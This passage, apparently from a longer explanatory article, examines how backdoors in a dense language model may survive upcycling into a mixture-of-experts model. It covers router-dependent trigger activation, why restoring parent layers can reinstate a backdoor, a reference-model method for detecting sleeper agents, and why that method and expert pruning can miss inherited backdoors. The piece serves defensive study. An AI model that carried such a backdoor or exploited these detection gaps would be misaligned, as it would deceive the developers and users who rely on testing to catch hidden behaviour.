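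A backdoor that survived only in idle experts would also need a way to be activated. In the attacks on finished models, the attacker could study the existing router. Someone who poisons a dense parent has to choose a trigger before the new router exists, so they can't know which experts will receive it. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their triggers would keep working in models that others have adapted separately, since the routing may differ.

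The router could therefore easily send the trigger to experts that have lost the backdoor, as in the earlier invented example, where it picked two weak experts. This would be the clearest case of routing hiding an inherited backdoor, but the attacker couldn't use the backdoor unless later fine-tuning changed the routing. To find the remaining copies, a tester would need the correct trigger and would have to force it through the experts that still have the backdoor.

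### When the only reference is the backdoored parent

The expert replacement in *BADMOE* worked because the researchers had the clean model from before the attack. According to *DUP* (2025), methods for removing backdoors from language models usually need either full retraining or additional clean models. A developer who has upcycled a downloaded checkpoint may have no earlier version of the experts except the dense parent's layers. If the backdoor came from that parent, restoring its layers would restore the backdoor. It could even make the backdoor stronger, because further training may already have weakened it in some experts.

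The same problem affects detection. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, describes a method that compares a suspect model with a clean reference. The researchers train the reference to reproduce the suspect's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Ordinary prompts contain almost no information about a backdoor, so the reference doesn't learn it, and the models differ greatly on prompts that involve it.

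The method can give clues to a backdoor even when a prompt lacks the exact trigger. One test model had a backdoor that responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate it, but their differences were about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and have no results for MoE models.

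A reader pointed out in the comments that the method fails if the reference model has the same hidden behaviour, because the difference between the models then disappears. Using several reference models doesn't solve this if they all inherited the behaviour from the same base model.

An upcycled model's dense parent is the model most likely to have the same backdoor, which makes it a risky reference even though the two share much of their structure. A reference from another family is less likely to share the backdoor but gives a weaker signal. When a Qwen model was the reference for a Llama model, scores on trigger prompts fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to about 3–4. That might be enough to detect the trigger itself but not prompts that resemble it.

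An earlier checkpoint of the parent could be a better choice if someone added the backdoor late, for example during fine-tuning. The pretrained version may then be clean, and the developer could use it as a reference or upcycle it instead. This would not help if the parent learned the backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, because every later checkpoint might have it.

*Lethe* (2025) explains that traditional pruning works because the neurons affected by a backdoor are inactive on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Defences that remove idle experts apply a similar idea to whole experts. They don't need a reference, but their assumption may be false for inherited backdoors. Pruning can't help while every expert still has the backdoor. If only the busy experts kept it, pruning would remove the clean ones and could make the backdoor stronger.

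Developers would do better to test the dense parent before upcycling it, because it has only one copy of each layer to examine and no routing that could separate the trigger from the backdoor. An unknown trigger would still be hard to find, but if developers found a backdoor at this stage, they would not have to repair eight experts per layer.
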